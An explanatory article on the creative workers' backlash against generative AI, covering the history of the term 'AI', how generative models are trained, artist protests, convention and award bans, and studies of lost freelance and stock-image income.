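# The backlash against generative AI among creative workers, and the dispute over the word "AI"

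## What do "AI", "generative AI" and "general AI" mean?

Generative artificial intelligence (generative AI) is software that produces new text, images, sound, video or computer code from patterns learned from existing works. Since 2022, when image generators and the chatbot ChatGPT came into wide use, artists, writers, actors and musicians have protested against it, gone on strike over it and sued the companies that build it. Much of the public now dislikes it too. Most creative workers' groups demand that developers ask before training software on someone's work, credit the people whose work they use, and pay them.

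People arguing about generative AI usually just call it "AI", a much broader term that also covers software that flags tumours on medical scans, software that picks the next video on a streaming site, and hypothetical machines more capable than any person. A complaint about an image generator easily becomes a complaint about AI in general, and someone who defends AI may be thinking of a cancer detector. Some critics would like to drop the word, and governments define it in several ways. The term was already loose when it first appeared in a 1955 grant application.

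### Where the name came from

John McCarthy, who taught mathematics at Dartmouth College, wanted to bring together researchers interested in thinking machines in the summer of 1956. He applied to the Rockefeller Foundation for money with Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories. The Oxford English Dictionary gives their application as the first use of "artificial intelligence", according to Language Log's *The history of "artificial intelligence"*. But McCarthy said in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007) that he had a vague feeling of having heard the phrase before, though he had never managed to track it down.

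McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) based *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Their topics included programs that use language, networks of simulated nerve cells ("neuron nets"), machines that improve themselves, and creativity. They suggested that imaginative thinking might be competent thinking plus some randomness guided by intuition, but called this guess clearly incomplete.

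McCarthy later gave two reasons for the name, neither of them financial. He wanted to distance the field from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In his review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a book of essays on the field, he wrote that he had wanted to avoid either accepting Norbert Wiener, the leading figure in cybernetics, as a guru or having to argue with him. He had also been disappointed by a collection of papers he edited with Shannon. Shannon had insisted on the sober title *Automata Studies*, and McCarthy found many of the papers they received pedestrian. For the workshop, he recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), he wanted to "nail the flag to the mast".

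Others, including the linguist Emily Bender (2026), call "artificial intelligence" a marketing term from its first use. Bender says it grouped diverse problems under a name that would appeal to the funder. The historian Thomas Haigh also traces the phrase to the search for research money, in an interview summarised by the podcast network TWiT. Artzi (2025), in *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI*, looked for something nefarious in the coinage but found only ordinary academic marketing and an effort to claim a field. The funding motive is plausible, since the phrase first appeared in a request for funds, but it remains an inference. It is also not obvious that the name impressed the foundation. The Rockefeller Archive Center records that McCarthy asked for $13,500 for two months and got $7,500 for five weeks from an official who described the subject as "mathematical models for thought"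 and the grant as a modest gamble.

Several guests at the workshop disliked the new name. Artzi quotes two histories of the field on the dispute. The alternatives included cybernetics, automata studies and machine intelligence. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had already written a program that proved theorems in logic, preferred "complex information processing" and kept using that term for some years.

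### From hand-written rules to machine learning

*Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (2025) describes the connotations of "artificial intelligence" as shifting with whatever approach was dominant at the time. Newell and Simon worked on symbolic programs, which manipulate statements according to explicit rules. A later variety, the expert system, applied rules that programmers had drawn from human specialists. In *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence*, Hawley (2019) gives the example of TurboTax, tax software that asks a series of questions and follows a decision tree that people wrote. He puts IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, in the same tradition.

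In machine learning, by contrast, the programmer supplies examples and a procedure for adjusting the program until its answers fit them. *Learning to Play* (2026) attributes the revival of interest in AI after 2000 to the successes of this approach in search, vision, speech and robotics. Hawley notes that machine learning developed mainly around cybernetics, Wiener's field, so the name McCarthy chose to distance his work from that field now covers much of what came from it. In Artzi's account, funding programmes and public communication did more than researchers to attach the label "AI" to machine learning.

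Older tools lost the label "AI" as they became familiar. Hawley observes that people say "facial recognition" or "speech-to-text" where they might once have said "AI". In a conversation quoted by the designer Maggie Appleton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of driving directions. The phone computes the route with a classic AI algorithm from the late 1960s and early 1970s, but "no one thinks of that as AI anymore".

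### Predictive, generative and general AI

Despite all these changes, "AI" still loosely means software that does tasks people associate with human intelligence. In April 2023, the policy institute Chatham House described much the same definition as the usual one among policymakers. The definition covers several quite different kinds of software.

Predictive AI classifies, scores or forecasts. A bank's fraud-checking software, for example, estimates how likely each card payment is to be fraudulent, and the bank may block the payment if the estimate is high. Programs that detect tumours, rank job applicants or estimate whether a defendant will offend again are also predictive AI. These systems can do serious damage. Chatham House mentions fraud scores that lead to wrongful accusations and hiring software that favours one group of applicants.

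Generative AI produces new material of the same kind as its training data. For example, ChatGPT can draft a letter, and Midjourney and Stable Diffusion can make a picture from a typed description.

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), means a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Definitions differ on how broad those abilities must be and whether the system must match an average person or an expert, so people can disagree about how close the same model comes. There is no agreed everyday example. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that Shane Legg, a former employee of his, suggested the phrase for a book title. Goertzel learned some years later that Mark Gubrud had already used it in a 1997 article on future technology and its risks. The words "general" and "generative" are similar by accident, but the abbreviations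 AGI and GenAI make the two terms easy to confuse.

In its older sense, "superintelligence" means a system far more capable than people at all kinds of tasks. No system in everyday use fits that definition. A chess program on an ordinary phone can beat the best human players, but only at chess. Since September 2026, the US executive branch has also used "superintelligence" as its name for all AI, including systems like a bank's fraud check.

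### How a generative model gets from works to output

Text and image generators are both trained on large collections of works made by people, and the dispute over consent starts with the use of those works. A text model is trained roughly as follows.

1. The developer gathers web pages, books, articles and computer code. For a large model this comes to trillions of words, many of them under copyright.
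2. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each kind of token a number.
3. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It is a neural network, in practice a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers called parameters.
4. The training program looks up the token that actually came next and computes a penalty, normally $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to that token.
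5. The program works out which way to nudge each parameter so that the penalty shrinks, makes the nudges, and moves on to more text.

Suppose a novelist wrote that a woman put up her umbrella because of the rain. If "rain" is a single token and the model gave it a probability of 0.6, the penalty is about 0.5. If the model gave it 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6 and the correction is usually larger. Every sentence in the collection can be used this way, with the writer's own words as the correct answers. This is why developers want so much writing and can use it without paying anyone to label it first.

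The developer then trains the model further on sample conversations and on people's ratings of its replies, which turns a program that continues text into a chatbot. When a user types a request, the model computes probabilities for the next token. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The 1955 proposal was roughly right to expect controlled randomness to matter, whether or not the result counts as creative.

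Many image generators, Stable Diffusion among them, use a method called diffusion. The developer collects pictures with captions, often from the web. During training the program takes a picture $x_0$ and mixes random noise $\varepsilon$ into it:

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The number $a_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the picture remains. The network receives the noisy version, the noise level and the caption, and estimates the noise. Training reduces the squared difference between that estimate and the noise the program added. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the picture to save computation. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and a user's description. The network estimates the noise, the program removes some of it, and after repeated steps a picture emerges. Because captions often name the artist, typing an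 illustrator's name can pull the result towards that person's style.

The finished model consists of its parameters and runs without the novels and paintings it was trained on. It can still sometimes reproduce passages or pictures almost exactly, especially ones that occurred many times in training. A developer cannot easily remove one author's contribution, because each work slightly changed a vast number of parameters. To have much effect, permission has to come before training, while the developer is still gathering the works.

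Many predictive models are trained in a similar way to generative models, by making a guess, measuring the error and adjusting the model to reduce it. But a tumour detector trained on scans produces a score, while an image generator trained on illustrations produces illustrations.

### One model, several headings

These categories describe how a system is used at least as much as how it is built. A general-purpose model is one trained model that can serve many uses, such as the model behind a chatbot. It is plainly generative AI when it writes a poem, but when a user pastes in a customer's email and asks whether it is a complaint, the same model does a predictive system's job by generating the word "yes" or "no". In both cases it works by predicting one token at a time. MIT Horizon's *What is AI?* attributes the breadth of such systems to the fact that analysing and generating language is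 one task that can seem like many.

Generative AI is also used outside the arts. In 2023 Google DeepMind's FunSearch used a language model to write candidate programs, kept the ones that scored well in automatic tests, and found new constructions for the cap set problem in mathematics. Some people also regard the most capable general-purpose models as a route to general AI, or an early form of it. So an illustrator who objects to "generative AI" and an investor excited about "AGI" may be talking about the same product.

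### What "AI" came to mean after 2022

When Hawley surveyed the term "AI" in 2019, his examples were chess programs, tax software, image recognition and voice assistants. OpenAI launched the image generator DALL-E in January 2021. Midjourney and Stable Diffusion followed in 2022, and ChatGPT in November of that year. On 15 March 2023, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) posted a remark on his blog that "AI" had been a marketing term for some time, and that people had mostly used it to mean deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks), especially systems that interpret images. "Now, 'AI' in people's minds means generative models." According to the remark, the older methods still existed, but popular culture had become excited about something else.

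That is an early and well-placed impression, but only surveys from before and after 2022 could show how far the meaning moved, and among whom. The wider sense stayed in use. A month after Willison's post, Chatham House wrote about AI in fraud detection, hiring software, self-driving cars and criminal risk scores, with ChatGPT as one example among many. MIT Horizon defines AI as the use of computers to make automated decisions or predictions, which describes the bank's fraud check better than it describes Midjourney.

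The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare the resulting confusion to a world in which "vehicle" is the only word for any means of transport. People there argue furiously about whether vehicles are good for the environment, without noticing that one side is talking about bikes and the other about trucks. Dahlgren reproduces the analogy in *AI is not AI is not AI*.

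## How did creative workers organise against generative AI?

On 29 August 2022, the Colorado State Fair gave first prize in one of its digital art categories to *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture that Jason M. Allen had made with Midjourney. Allen was one of 11 competitors in the division for students and amateurs, and he won $300. He had disclosed that he used Midjourney, and he said he went through at least 624 prompts and revisions before editing the result in Photoshop. The two judges later said they had not realised Midjourney was an AI program but would have given him the prize anyway. There was little argument at the fair itself, but some artists on social media were angry. From 2023, the fair required entrants to say whether they had used AI.

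Disclosure was artists' mildest demand over the next four years. Some campaigns wanted developers to get permission and pay for the works they train on. Others wanted shows, shops and competitions to reject AI pictures and stories, whatever the model was trained on. Many people supported both demands, but a generator trained entirely on licensed paintings would satisfy only the first, because a convention that bans AI art would still reject its pictures.

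### The ArtStation protest

ArtStation is a portfolio website for artists who work in games, film and animation. In early December 2022, AI images began to appear on its front page. On 13 December, users started uploading the same protest picture to their portfolios. It showed the letters "AI" under a red "no" sign, with the caption "No to AI generated images". Vice's *Artists Are Revolting Against AI Art on ArtStation* traces the protest to the illustrator Nicholas Kole. He had seen a colleague post the picture, which another illustrator had designed, and noticed it slipping down the page while an AI image stayed popular. He posted it too and invited his Twitter followers to join in. Within a week, users had uploaded it thousands of times and it dominated the site's trending page, according to Artnet News' *Independent Artists Are Fighting Back Against A.I. Image Generators*.

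Some protesters wanted ArtStation to ban AI images, and others would have settled for compulsory labels. The company, owned by the games developer Epic Games, replied on 14 December that its guidelines did not prohibit AI tools and that it did not want to become a "gatekeeper". It encouraged users to be open about how they worked. WN Hub's *Artists organized protests on ArtStation* reported that the company's one concession was a set of tags that artists could use to forbid training on their work. These tags are effective only if the people gathering training data respect them. Kole called the response "inadequate and evasive".

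Getty Images and Shutterstock, which sell stock pictures, had already banned the upload and sale of AI images. Vice attributes the bans to worries about copyright. Both companies later offered their own image generators, so they were evidently more worried about legal risk than about machines making pictures.

### Open letters and advertisements

The composer Ed Newton-Rex started the largest petition. He had founded an early AI music company and later run the audio team at Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. He resigned in 2023 because Stability AI held that it could train on copyrighted work without a licence. In his one-sentence petition, published in October 2024, he called unlicensed training "a major, unjust threat to the livelihoods of the people behind those works" and said that it must not be permitted.

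The statement had 11,500 signatories at launch, including the actor Julianne Moore and the musicians Thom Yorke and Björn Ulvaeus (Saliba and Cho, 2024, *Generative AI is disrupting creative communities, here's how they are fighting back*). The count soon passed 25,000 (Hyperallergic, *25K+ Artists Decry “Unlicensed Use of Creative Works” to Train AI*), and King's College London's *Ed Newton-Rex* puts it at more than 50,000. These are large numbers for a petition among professionals, but they don't show what share of creative workers agree, because nobody counted the people who saw the statement and declined to sign.

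The Art Newspaper (2024) quotes Newton-Rex's argument that generative AI companies should pay for the data they use. He said they need people, computing power and data, and may spend $1 million on one engineer and up to $1 billion on building one model, yet expect to get the data for free. He also disliked the phrase "training data" because he thought it dehumanised people's writing, art and music.

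In March 2025, more than 400 Hollywood professionals, including Ben Stiller and Mark Ruffalo, sent the White House an open letter about copyright. They tried to recruit allies from outside the arts. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Artists Speak Out on the Harms of Unlicensed AI "Ingestion"*, they argued that AI companies' demands for unrestricted access to data also threatened scientists, architects and everyone else who produces intellectual property on a computer.

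The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition whose members include the American Federation of Musicians, launched "Stealing Isn't Innovation" on 22 January 2026. It ran print and digital advertisements, including a full spread in *The New York Times*, as script.ie (2026) had announced beforehand. According to WSTW, nearly 800 creators backed it, including Cyndi Lauper, Questlove and R.E.M. The campaign described AI companies' conduct as "illegal mass harvesting", a claim that was still being litigated.

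The coalition's demands were more moderate than its slogan. It wanted companies to disclose what they train on, get licences and pay, and WSTW notes that it was not asking for a ban on AI. IPWatchdog's *Creators Launch Campaign to Counter Big Tech’s Alleged AI Copyright Theft* (2026) reports that the campaign cited licensing deals several AI companies had already signed as evidence that a market for training rights can work. Complete Music Update (2026) quotes the declaration as saying, "It is possible to have it all". Someone who thinks AI pictures have no place in art could sign the declaration, but would not get what they wanted if the campaign succeeded.

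### Tilly Norwood

In September 2025, performers focused their anger on Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated character resembling a young woman. Eline van der Velden, a Dutch actor and producer whose company generates the character, presented it at an industry event at the Zurich Film Festival and said several talent agencies were interested in representing it. The trade publication *Deadline* repeated this as fact, and the story spread within days.

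SAG-AFTRA, the US actors' union, replied that Norwood was "not an actor" but a computer-generated character, built by a program trained on performers' work without permission or payment. The union also objected that Norwood has no life experience or emotion to draw on, in a statement reproduced in Understanding AI's *An AI “tsunami” is coming for Hollywood*. A licence fee would address only the complaint about payment. Emily Blunt begged agencies not to sign the character, and Natasha Lyonne said every guild should boycott any agency that did. The British and Canadian actors' unions also condemned Norwood.

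Two prominent agencies, Gersh and WME, announced that they would not sign Norwood. The outcry may not have changed any agency's plans, since the only evidence that one had been interested was van der Velden's own remark. She called Norwood a creative work and denied that the character was a replacement for a human being. Her company went on to release a Norwood music video in March 2026 and announced a feature film in July.

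### Bans by conventions, awards and shops

Artists had more success with organisations that depend on their goodwill. San Diego Comic-Con, the best-known comics convention in the United States, runs an art show where 116 artists sold more than 800 items in 2025, according to Comics Beat. Since at least 2024, its rules had allowed artists to display AI work if they labelled it and did not sell it, Times of San Diego reported. The rule went unnoticed for two years before the convention changed it, according to Bleeding Cool's *After Two Years Of No-One Noticing, SDCC Changes Its A.I. Art Policy*.

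In January 2026 the concept artist Karla Ortiz used the social network Bluesky to criticise San Diego Comic-Con's art show rule, which let artists display AI work but not sell it. The convention changed the rule less than 24 hours after the issue came up, according to Graphic Policy's *San Diego Comic-Con Quietly Updates its Art Show AI Policy Reversing Course* (2026). The new rule excludes anything created by AI "either partially or wholly" and makes the show's coordinator the sole judge of doubtful cases. The change cost Comic-Con almost nothing, since it already barred sales of AI work. GalaxyCon, DragonCon and Emerald City Comic Con had already acted against AI art, according to Animation Magazine's *San Diego Comic-Con Bans AI from Art Show* (2026).

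Ortiz had told a US Senate hearing in July 2023 that she was "not fundamentally opposed to Generative AI" but wanted it to be fair to the people whose work it depends on. Asking for licences in Washington is consistent with asking for a ban at Comic-Con, since she may think an art show should be for people's work even if every developer pays for licences.

The Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association (SFWA), which runs the Nebula Awards, made a similar reversal on 19 December 2025. That day it told members that stories "wholly written" by large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind ChatGPT, could not compete. Authors who had used an LLM at any point would have to disclose it, and voters would see on the ballot how they had used it. Members were furious that partly generated stories could reach the ballot. The writer Sanford argued that because a ballot has a fixed number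 of places, each partly generated story on it would displace one written unaided. Labelling the generated story would not help the human author who had already lost a place.

Within hours the board held two more votes and excluded work that an LLM had written "either wholly or partially", according to SFWA's *AMENDED RULES for the Nebula Awards* (2025). It apologised three days later. Jane Friedman, who writes about the publishing business, found both the outrage and the board's reversal predictable. Around the same time Bandcamp, an online music shop, also turned against generative AI, according to TechCrunch's *Science fiction writers, Comic-Con say goodbye to AI*.

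Comic-Con's rule bans "Artificial Intelligence" without defining it. Photo-editing programs have used machine learning for years to select a figure or remove dust from a scan, so a literal reading might ban much ordinary digital painting. Everyone seems to understand that the rule means image generators, and the coordinator can apply common sense. The Nebula rule is much clearer because it names generative LLM tools, but it is awkward to enforce. Gizmodo explains that under the amended rules, authors who accept a nomination must disclose any LLM use, which disqualifies them. Enforcement therefore relies on honesty, and someone who hides having generated half a book may keep a nomination that another author would lose for admitting to a chatbot's help with one paragraph.

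### Leaving Instagram and Facebook

In autumn 2026 some artists began to leave the platforms where they find customers. Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, had proposed new terms for business accounts that would let it scrape, or automatically copy, the account holders' own websites. For an illustrator, that could include an online shop and a whole portfolio.

According to *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* (Tameez, 2026), Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, first reported on Meta's terms of service on 15 October. They were due to take effect on 30 October. On 16 October Meta removed the word "train" and limited its use of scraped material to "advertising and business products", though legal experts warned that the permission was still broad. Meta postponed the terms to 20 November on 23 October, then shelved them indefinitely on 5 November.

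On 22 October, Megan Wimberley, founder of the group Cowgirl Artists of America, called for a "Meta blackout" in which artists would stop posting from 30 October to 6 November, according to 凤凰网's *AI仿作播放5000万次，Meta条款风波下艺术家用删除账号投票* (2026), a Chinese retelling of a CNN report. By late November she was deleting all her Meta accounts. Samantha Waldron, a photographer in Wisconsin, called Meta's terms the last straw and removed her studio's Facebook pages and most of its Instagram posts.

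Besides the terms, artists faced people who used AI to copy their work. BNN Bloomberg's *Artists are quitting Instagram and Facebook* (2026), which carries the CNN report, describes the case of Matty Burnham, a British watercolour painter. In 2024 he found an account that had made AI versions of his paintings and was selling them through fake profiles. He traced it to Ho Chi Minh City but never learned who ran it. Andrew Scott, a New York painter, wrote to someone who admitted using his work as the starting point for AI videos, one of which had 50 million views. Scott explained how this harmed his living, but the imitator unfollowed him and kept making the videos.

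It is unclear how many artists left Facebook and Instagram. CNN spoke to more than a dozen, and an artists' guild told it that "many" were removing their accounts. Their reasons were mixed. Some goodbye messages cited Meta's politics, according to Slashdot's *Artists Are Quitting Facebook and Instagram* (2026), which quotes CNN's report at length. The artists cannot take most of the credit for stopping Meta's terms, because news publishers had protested, courts in Norway and Brazil had issued preliminary injunctions, the UK competition regulator had opened an investigation, and two US senators from different parties had told Meta to withdraw the terms.

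### How artists police one another

Most of the pressure on individuals is informal. An artist who uses AI openly risks insults, lost followers and lost commissions. In October 2024 the filmmaker PJ Accetturo released an AI-made trailer for an imaginary live-action version of *Princess Mononoke*, an animated film by Hayao Miyazaki. It got 22 million views, along with hundreds of insults and death threats. Artists who try to use AI ethically can still face this anger. Lyonne, who had called for the boycott over Tilly Norwood, is also a co-founder of an AI studio. *Hollywood's AI war cools off* (Snow, 2026) describes the fury online when she announced a film that would use "ethical" AI.

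Blacklisting also happens, mostly in mild forms, such as Bluesky users sharing lists of accounts that post AI images so that others can block them all at once. It is much harder to establish whether studios or publishers refuse to hire people over AI use, since clients rarely have to say why they turned an artist down.

The pressure leads people to hide their use of AI. Ryan Hayden, a Hollywood talent agent, told Understanding AI that many people want "plausible deniability". He knows of an editor working with a major director who already uses AI, sometimes without others knowing. People also hide milder opinions. The actor Tess Dinerstein said she was not fundamentally against AI and could see its value in editing, but she takes a hard line on social media because grey areas are difficult to explain there and she does not want to look hypocritical. If many people do this, opposition to AI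 will look more unanimous than it is, and its use will look rarer.

Communities that punish AI use have to judge who has used it, and they make mistakes. In December 2022, moderators of Reddit's r/Art, a forum with more than 20 million members, banned the digital painter Ben Moran over a picture they believed was AI-generated. Moran offered to send them the working file. A moderator replied that the picture looked so much like AI that it made no difference whether Moran had painted it, and suggested finding another style. By that standard, artists can break the rule without using AI if their work resembles a generator's output.

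There seems to be no systematic count of false accusations among artists, so the evidence on who suffers most is indirect. In *Organic or Diffused*, Anna Yoo Jeong Ha and colleagues (2024) tested how well people and detection software could tell human art from AI imitations. The people included 13 artists experienced in spotting AI images, who did very well overall but mistook human work for AI more often than the best software did. Angry strangers without that experience probably make this mistake more often.

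There is evidence that people writing in a second language are at particular risk of having their work mistaken for AI. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 essays written by people for an English proficiency test. On average, the detectors labelled about 61% of them as AI, but made hardly any mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. Many of the detectors measured how predictable a text was. In effect, they averaged the penalty $-\ln p$ from the account of training above and treated a low average as a sign of machine writing. People who write in a second language tend to use common words in common orders, so a language model finds their sentences easy to predict. Detectors have changed a great deal since 2023, and school essays are not short stories, so the 61% figure can't be assumed to hold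 for today's writers. Human readers can easily make the same kind of mistake with plain or formulaic prose.

The best defence for an artist accused of using AI is to show the work in progress, with sketches, layered files or a video of it being made. Nancy Chen, a potter in Canada, posts videos of herself making the pieces she sells. She told CNN that she now worries about feeding the videos to AI, and asked how independent artists could show their work when openness might be used against them.

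### Artists who use the tools

Before turning to AI, Accetturo spent 15 years as a director, mostly of commercials, and raised millions for an animated series that stalled. Around the time of his trailer, he was himself calling for generators trained on licensed work. His studio now makes advertisements for companies such as Oracle and Popeyes, and he says the hostility has faded to almost nothing by comparison.

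Kavan Cardoza, a music video director and photographer, released an AI Batman film in December 2024. Warner Brothers took it down for copyright infringement, but other big studios contacted him, and he founded a studio with friends. He says the tools are "giving voices to creators that otherwise never would have had the voice". This is the strongest argument in favour of the tools, since most people with an idea for a film will never raise the money normally needed to make it. Cardoza still wanted real actors in his next short film, and to get SAG-AFTRA's approval he promised not to reuse their likenesses elsewhere. He also said he would probably shoot everything live if he had the budget.

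Other artists use AI for the parts of the job they don't enjoy. Gille Klabin, an independent director, uses it to make pitch documents and is comfortable with Adobe's tools because the company pays royalties on the stock images it trains them on. He told Understanding AI that most AI output was too rough for a finished film, though that may not be true of newer models. Antioch Hwang, who designs YouTube thumbnails, said business had never been better, because AI had helped so many new people start making videos. He expected this to last about three years.

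Several of the enthusiasts are gloomy about their own prospects and share much of the protesters' view of what is coming, but disagree with them about whether resistance can help. Cardoza thinks anyone will eventually be able to type a few sentences and get a full film. Accetturo calls AI a tsunami that will "wipe out everyone" and says he is handing out surfboards. The storyboard artist Vinny Dellay agrees that training on art without permission may be unfair, but thinks refusing to use the tools won't stop anyone else from using them. He advises artists to "adapt like cockroaches after a nuclear war".

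By June 2026, Snow was describing a shift in Hollywood from resistance to cautious adoption. Sandra Bullock told an industry audience to "lean into" AI without causing a scandal. Ben Affleck had sold an AI company to Netflix in March, and AI took up much less of the writers' union's new contract talks than it had during the 2023 strikes. Snow attributes the shift partly to other worries. Film and video employment in Los Angeles had fallen 30% from its late-2022 peak, studios were merging, and the writers' health fund was deep in deficit. Actors had also gained some protection, such as a YouTube tool for finding and reporting fakes of their faces.

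Snow's article relies on a few prominent examples, and the kind of AI involved matters. Affleck's company used AI to repair lighting and fill in missing shots after filming. An editor can welcome that and still oppose a synthetic actress. Illustrators are in a weaker position because image generators make the same thing they sell, finished pictures. Five months after Snow reported that Hollywood's fight over AI was easing, Burnham and Scott were still finding copies of their paintings online.

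## What do creative workers object to, and how strong is each objection?

Suppose a magazine stops hiring an illustrator and makes its pictures with a generator whose training data included her portfolio. She may object that the developer used her work without asking, that she has lost a client, and that the new pictures are not worth looking at. A licence fee would settle the complaint about permission but not bring the client back. If she found better-paid work elsewhere, she could still think the developer had wronged her. A reader who finds the generated pictures lifeless may not know or care whether anyone paid her.

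Campaigners often make all three complaints at once, as SAG-AFTRA did about Tilly Norwood, but they need different kinds of support. Sales records and job postings can show how much work people have lost, but not whether it was wrong to train on someone's paintings or whether a picture needs a human maker to be any good.

### Using work without permission

Taylor, Mire and colleagues interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States in spring 2024 for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026). Several called training "theft" or "stealing". One fan artist compared it with tracing. In fan art communities, drawing over someone else's picture without permission is taboo, but artists also publish templates called bases for others to draw over. The fan artist thought a model trained on work that people had offered would be like using a base.

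Posting a drawing online doesn't settle whether developers may use it. The artist invites people to look at it, and perhaps to learn from it, without agreeing to every other use. Developers used such drawings, usually without paying, to build commercial products, some of which compete with the artists.

The usual reply is that people learn the same way. A young novelist reads hundreds of books, picks up rhythms and plot devices, and later competes with some of the authors she read. She doesn't need their permission to learn from their books, and they don't own their styles. A model doesn't normally keep copies of the works it was trained on.

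The comparison holds up fairly well for borrowing. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for expressions of at least five words that appeared in no more than five other books and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the internet. These made up about 42% of the text in bestselling self-published novels with substantial AI text, 37% in self-published bestsellers with no detected AI text, and 19% in novels that had won or been nominated for major literary awards. The gap between the two groups of bestsellers was much smaller than the gap between either group and the award novels. Overlap does not prove that anyone copied a particular book, but human writers clearly reuse other people's phrases too.

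People also learn from things other than art. In Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Where Does the Human End?*, a Chinese digital painter says that when she draws a forest, she works from somewhere she has been, with its light and air, while AI only works out what a forest statistically looks like. "That's not creation, that's retrieval," she said in 2022. She is right that an image generator learned about forests from other people's pictures and captions, while she has stood in one, so the generator depends on existing works much more than a painter does. But "retrieval" is the wrong word, because the generator doesn't look up a stored forest.

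The biggest difference between a student who learns from an illustrator and an image generator is scale. The student becomes one more illustrator, with the same number of hours in the day, while a generator can serve millions of people at once. The company behind NovelAI, a writing tool, launched an anime-style image generator on 3 October 2022. By November, about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime and manga art, were AI-generated, according to *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026). People can reasonably accept something on a small scale and object to it on a large one. For example, anyone may recognise a stranger in the street, but many people would object to a camera network that identified every passer-by.

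Some reasons for letting people learn freely don't apply to companies. Learning is good for the student, and every art form needs new artists. A developer can argue that its model will be useful to customers, but that argument would equally justify giving the developer free electricity.

A defender of training could answer that scale affects how much harm the competition does, not whether anyone needed permission. On this view, if one person may study a painting without asking, so may a million people, or a machine. This argument has some force, and it suggests that the complaint about permission gets much of its strength from the complaint about livelihoods. Another of the Chinese painters connected the two when she said that AI's borrowing from her drawings was "stealing my future opportunities".

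"Theft" is too simple a word, because the artist still has the picture. The more defensible claim is that people should have a say in how their work is used, and a share of the proceeds, when it is an essential ingredient of a product that competes with them. This objection does not apply to a model trained only on licensed or out-of-copyright works. Courts are still deciding whether the law already gives artists such a right.

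Getting artists' permission would also leave some of them unhappy. One person Taylor and colleagues interviewed worried that a model trained with consent could still produce pictures demeaning to others. Another didn't trust developers to respect an opt-out and had stopped putting art online. *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025), based on interviews with 20 creative professionals, groups artists' demands under consent, credit and compensation. But some artists feared that a credit would tie their names to poor AI output, Meng, Chen and colleagues report in *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025).

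### Losing paid work

Creative workers object that AI threatens their livelihoods, because clients who used to pay for a picture can now generate one, and clients who still hire people can pay them less. Even an artist whose clients never use AI may lose income if generated work crowds hers out of search results.

The main reply is that generative AI is a new tool, like photography or computer graphics. *Expertise elevates AI usage* (2025) describes the view that such technologies change how people make art and create new professions without replacing artists. This may well be true of art in general, but photography could create a new profession and still ruin a portrait painter. Studies therefore have to measure what happens to people already in the market separately from the market's size.

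Researchers have often studied websites where clients post jobs for freelancers. In one study summarised in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), Demirci and colleagues found that postings for image creation fell by 17% after image generators appeared, and that postings for easily automated writing and coding jobs fell by 21% compared with more manual work. In another, Hui and colleagues found that freelancers in artistic professions lost both work and earnings. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) also lists double-digit declines in graphic design and 3D modelling jobs.

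Not every study agrees. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026) reports that Jing Liu and colleagues looked at the freelance platform Upwork in 2023 and found that demand fell for text work but not for image work, perhaps because image tools were still limited. It is also unclear whether a good reputation protects freelancers. The same review reports that better freelancers suffered less, while *From Producing to Validating* (2026) cites research in which top-rated freelancers did no better than the rest and may have done worse.

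#### Stock pictures

The best evidence on pictures comes from a large stock-image platform that began to accept AI images in December 2022, provided sellers labelled them. Because of copyright worries, it kept them out of pictures that show real brands. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, used this rule as a natural experiment. They collected about 3.3 million images under 1,841 search terms, 395 of which were brand names such as Starbucks. They then estimated the effect of AI as follows:

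$$\text{effect} = (\text{change where AI was allowed}) - (\text{change where AI was banned})$$

This method is called difference-in-differences. It removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general fall in demand for stock pictures.

The number of active sellers rose by 88% where the platform allowed AI, but the number not using AI fell by about 23%. Total image sales rose by 39%, while sales of non-AI images fell substantially. Stanford's business school, where Goldberg works, titled its summary *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025). The losses were larger for pictures of things than for pictures of people, which need a signed release from the person shown.

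The study has two weaknesses. Goldberg and Lam could see whether an image had ever sold but not how often, though they think most images sell at most once. If some photographers moved from tennis balls to Starbucks cups to get away from AI, that would have boosted the comparison group and made the loss look bigger than it was. This could explain some of the 23% fall, but I doubt it explains most of it.

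#### Illustrations on Pixiv

Kim and colleagues compared illustrators with comic artists on Pixiv, an art-sharing site. AI affected comic artists less because early generators were bad at drawing the same character from panel to panel. After the image generator NovelAI launched, illustrators who didn't use AI posted about 10% less relative to comic artists. The fall was 14% among those who linked to commercial sites, such as pages selling subscriptions.

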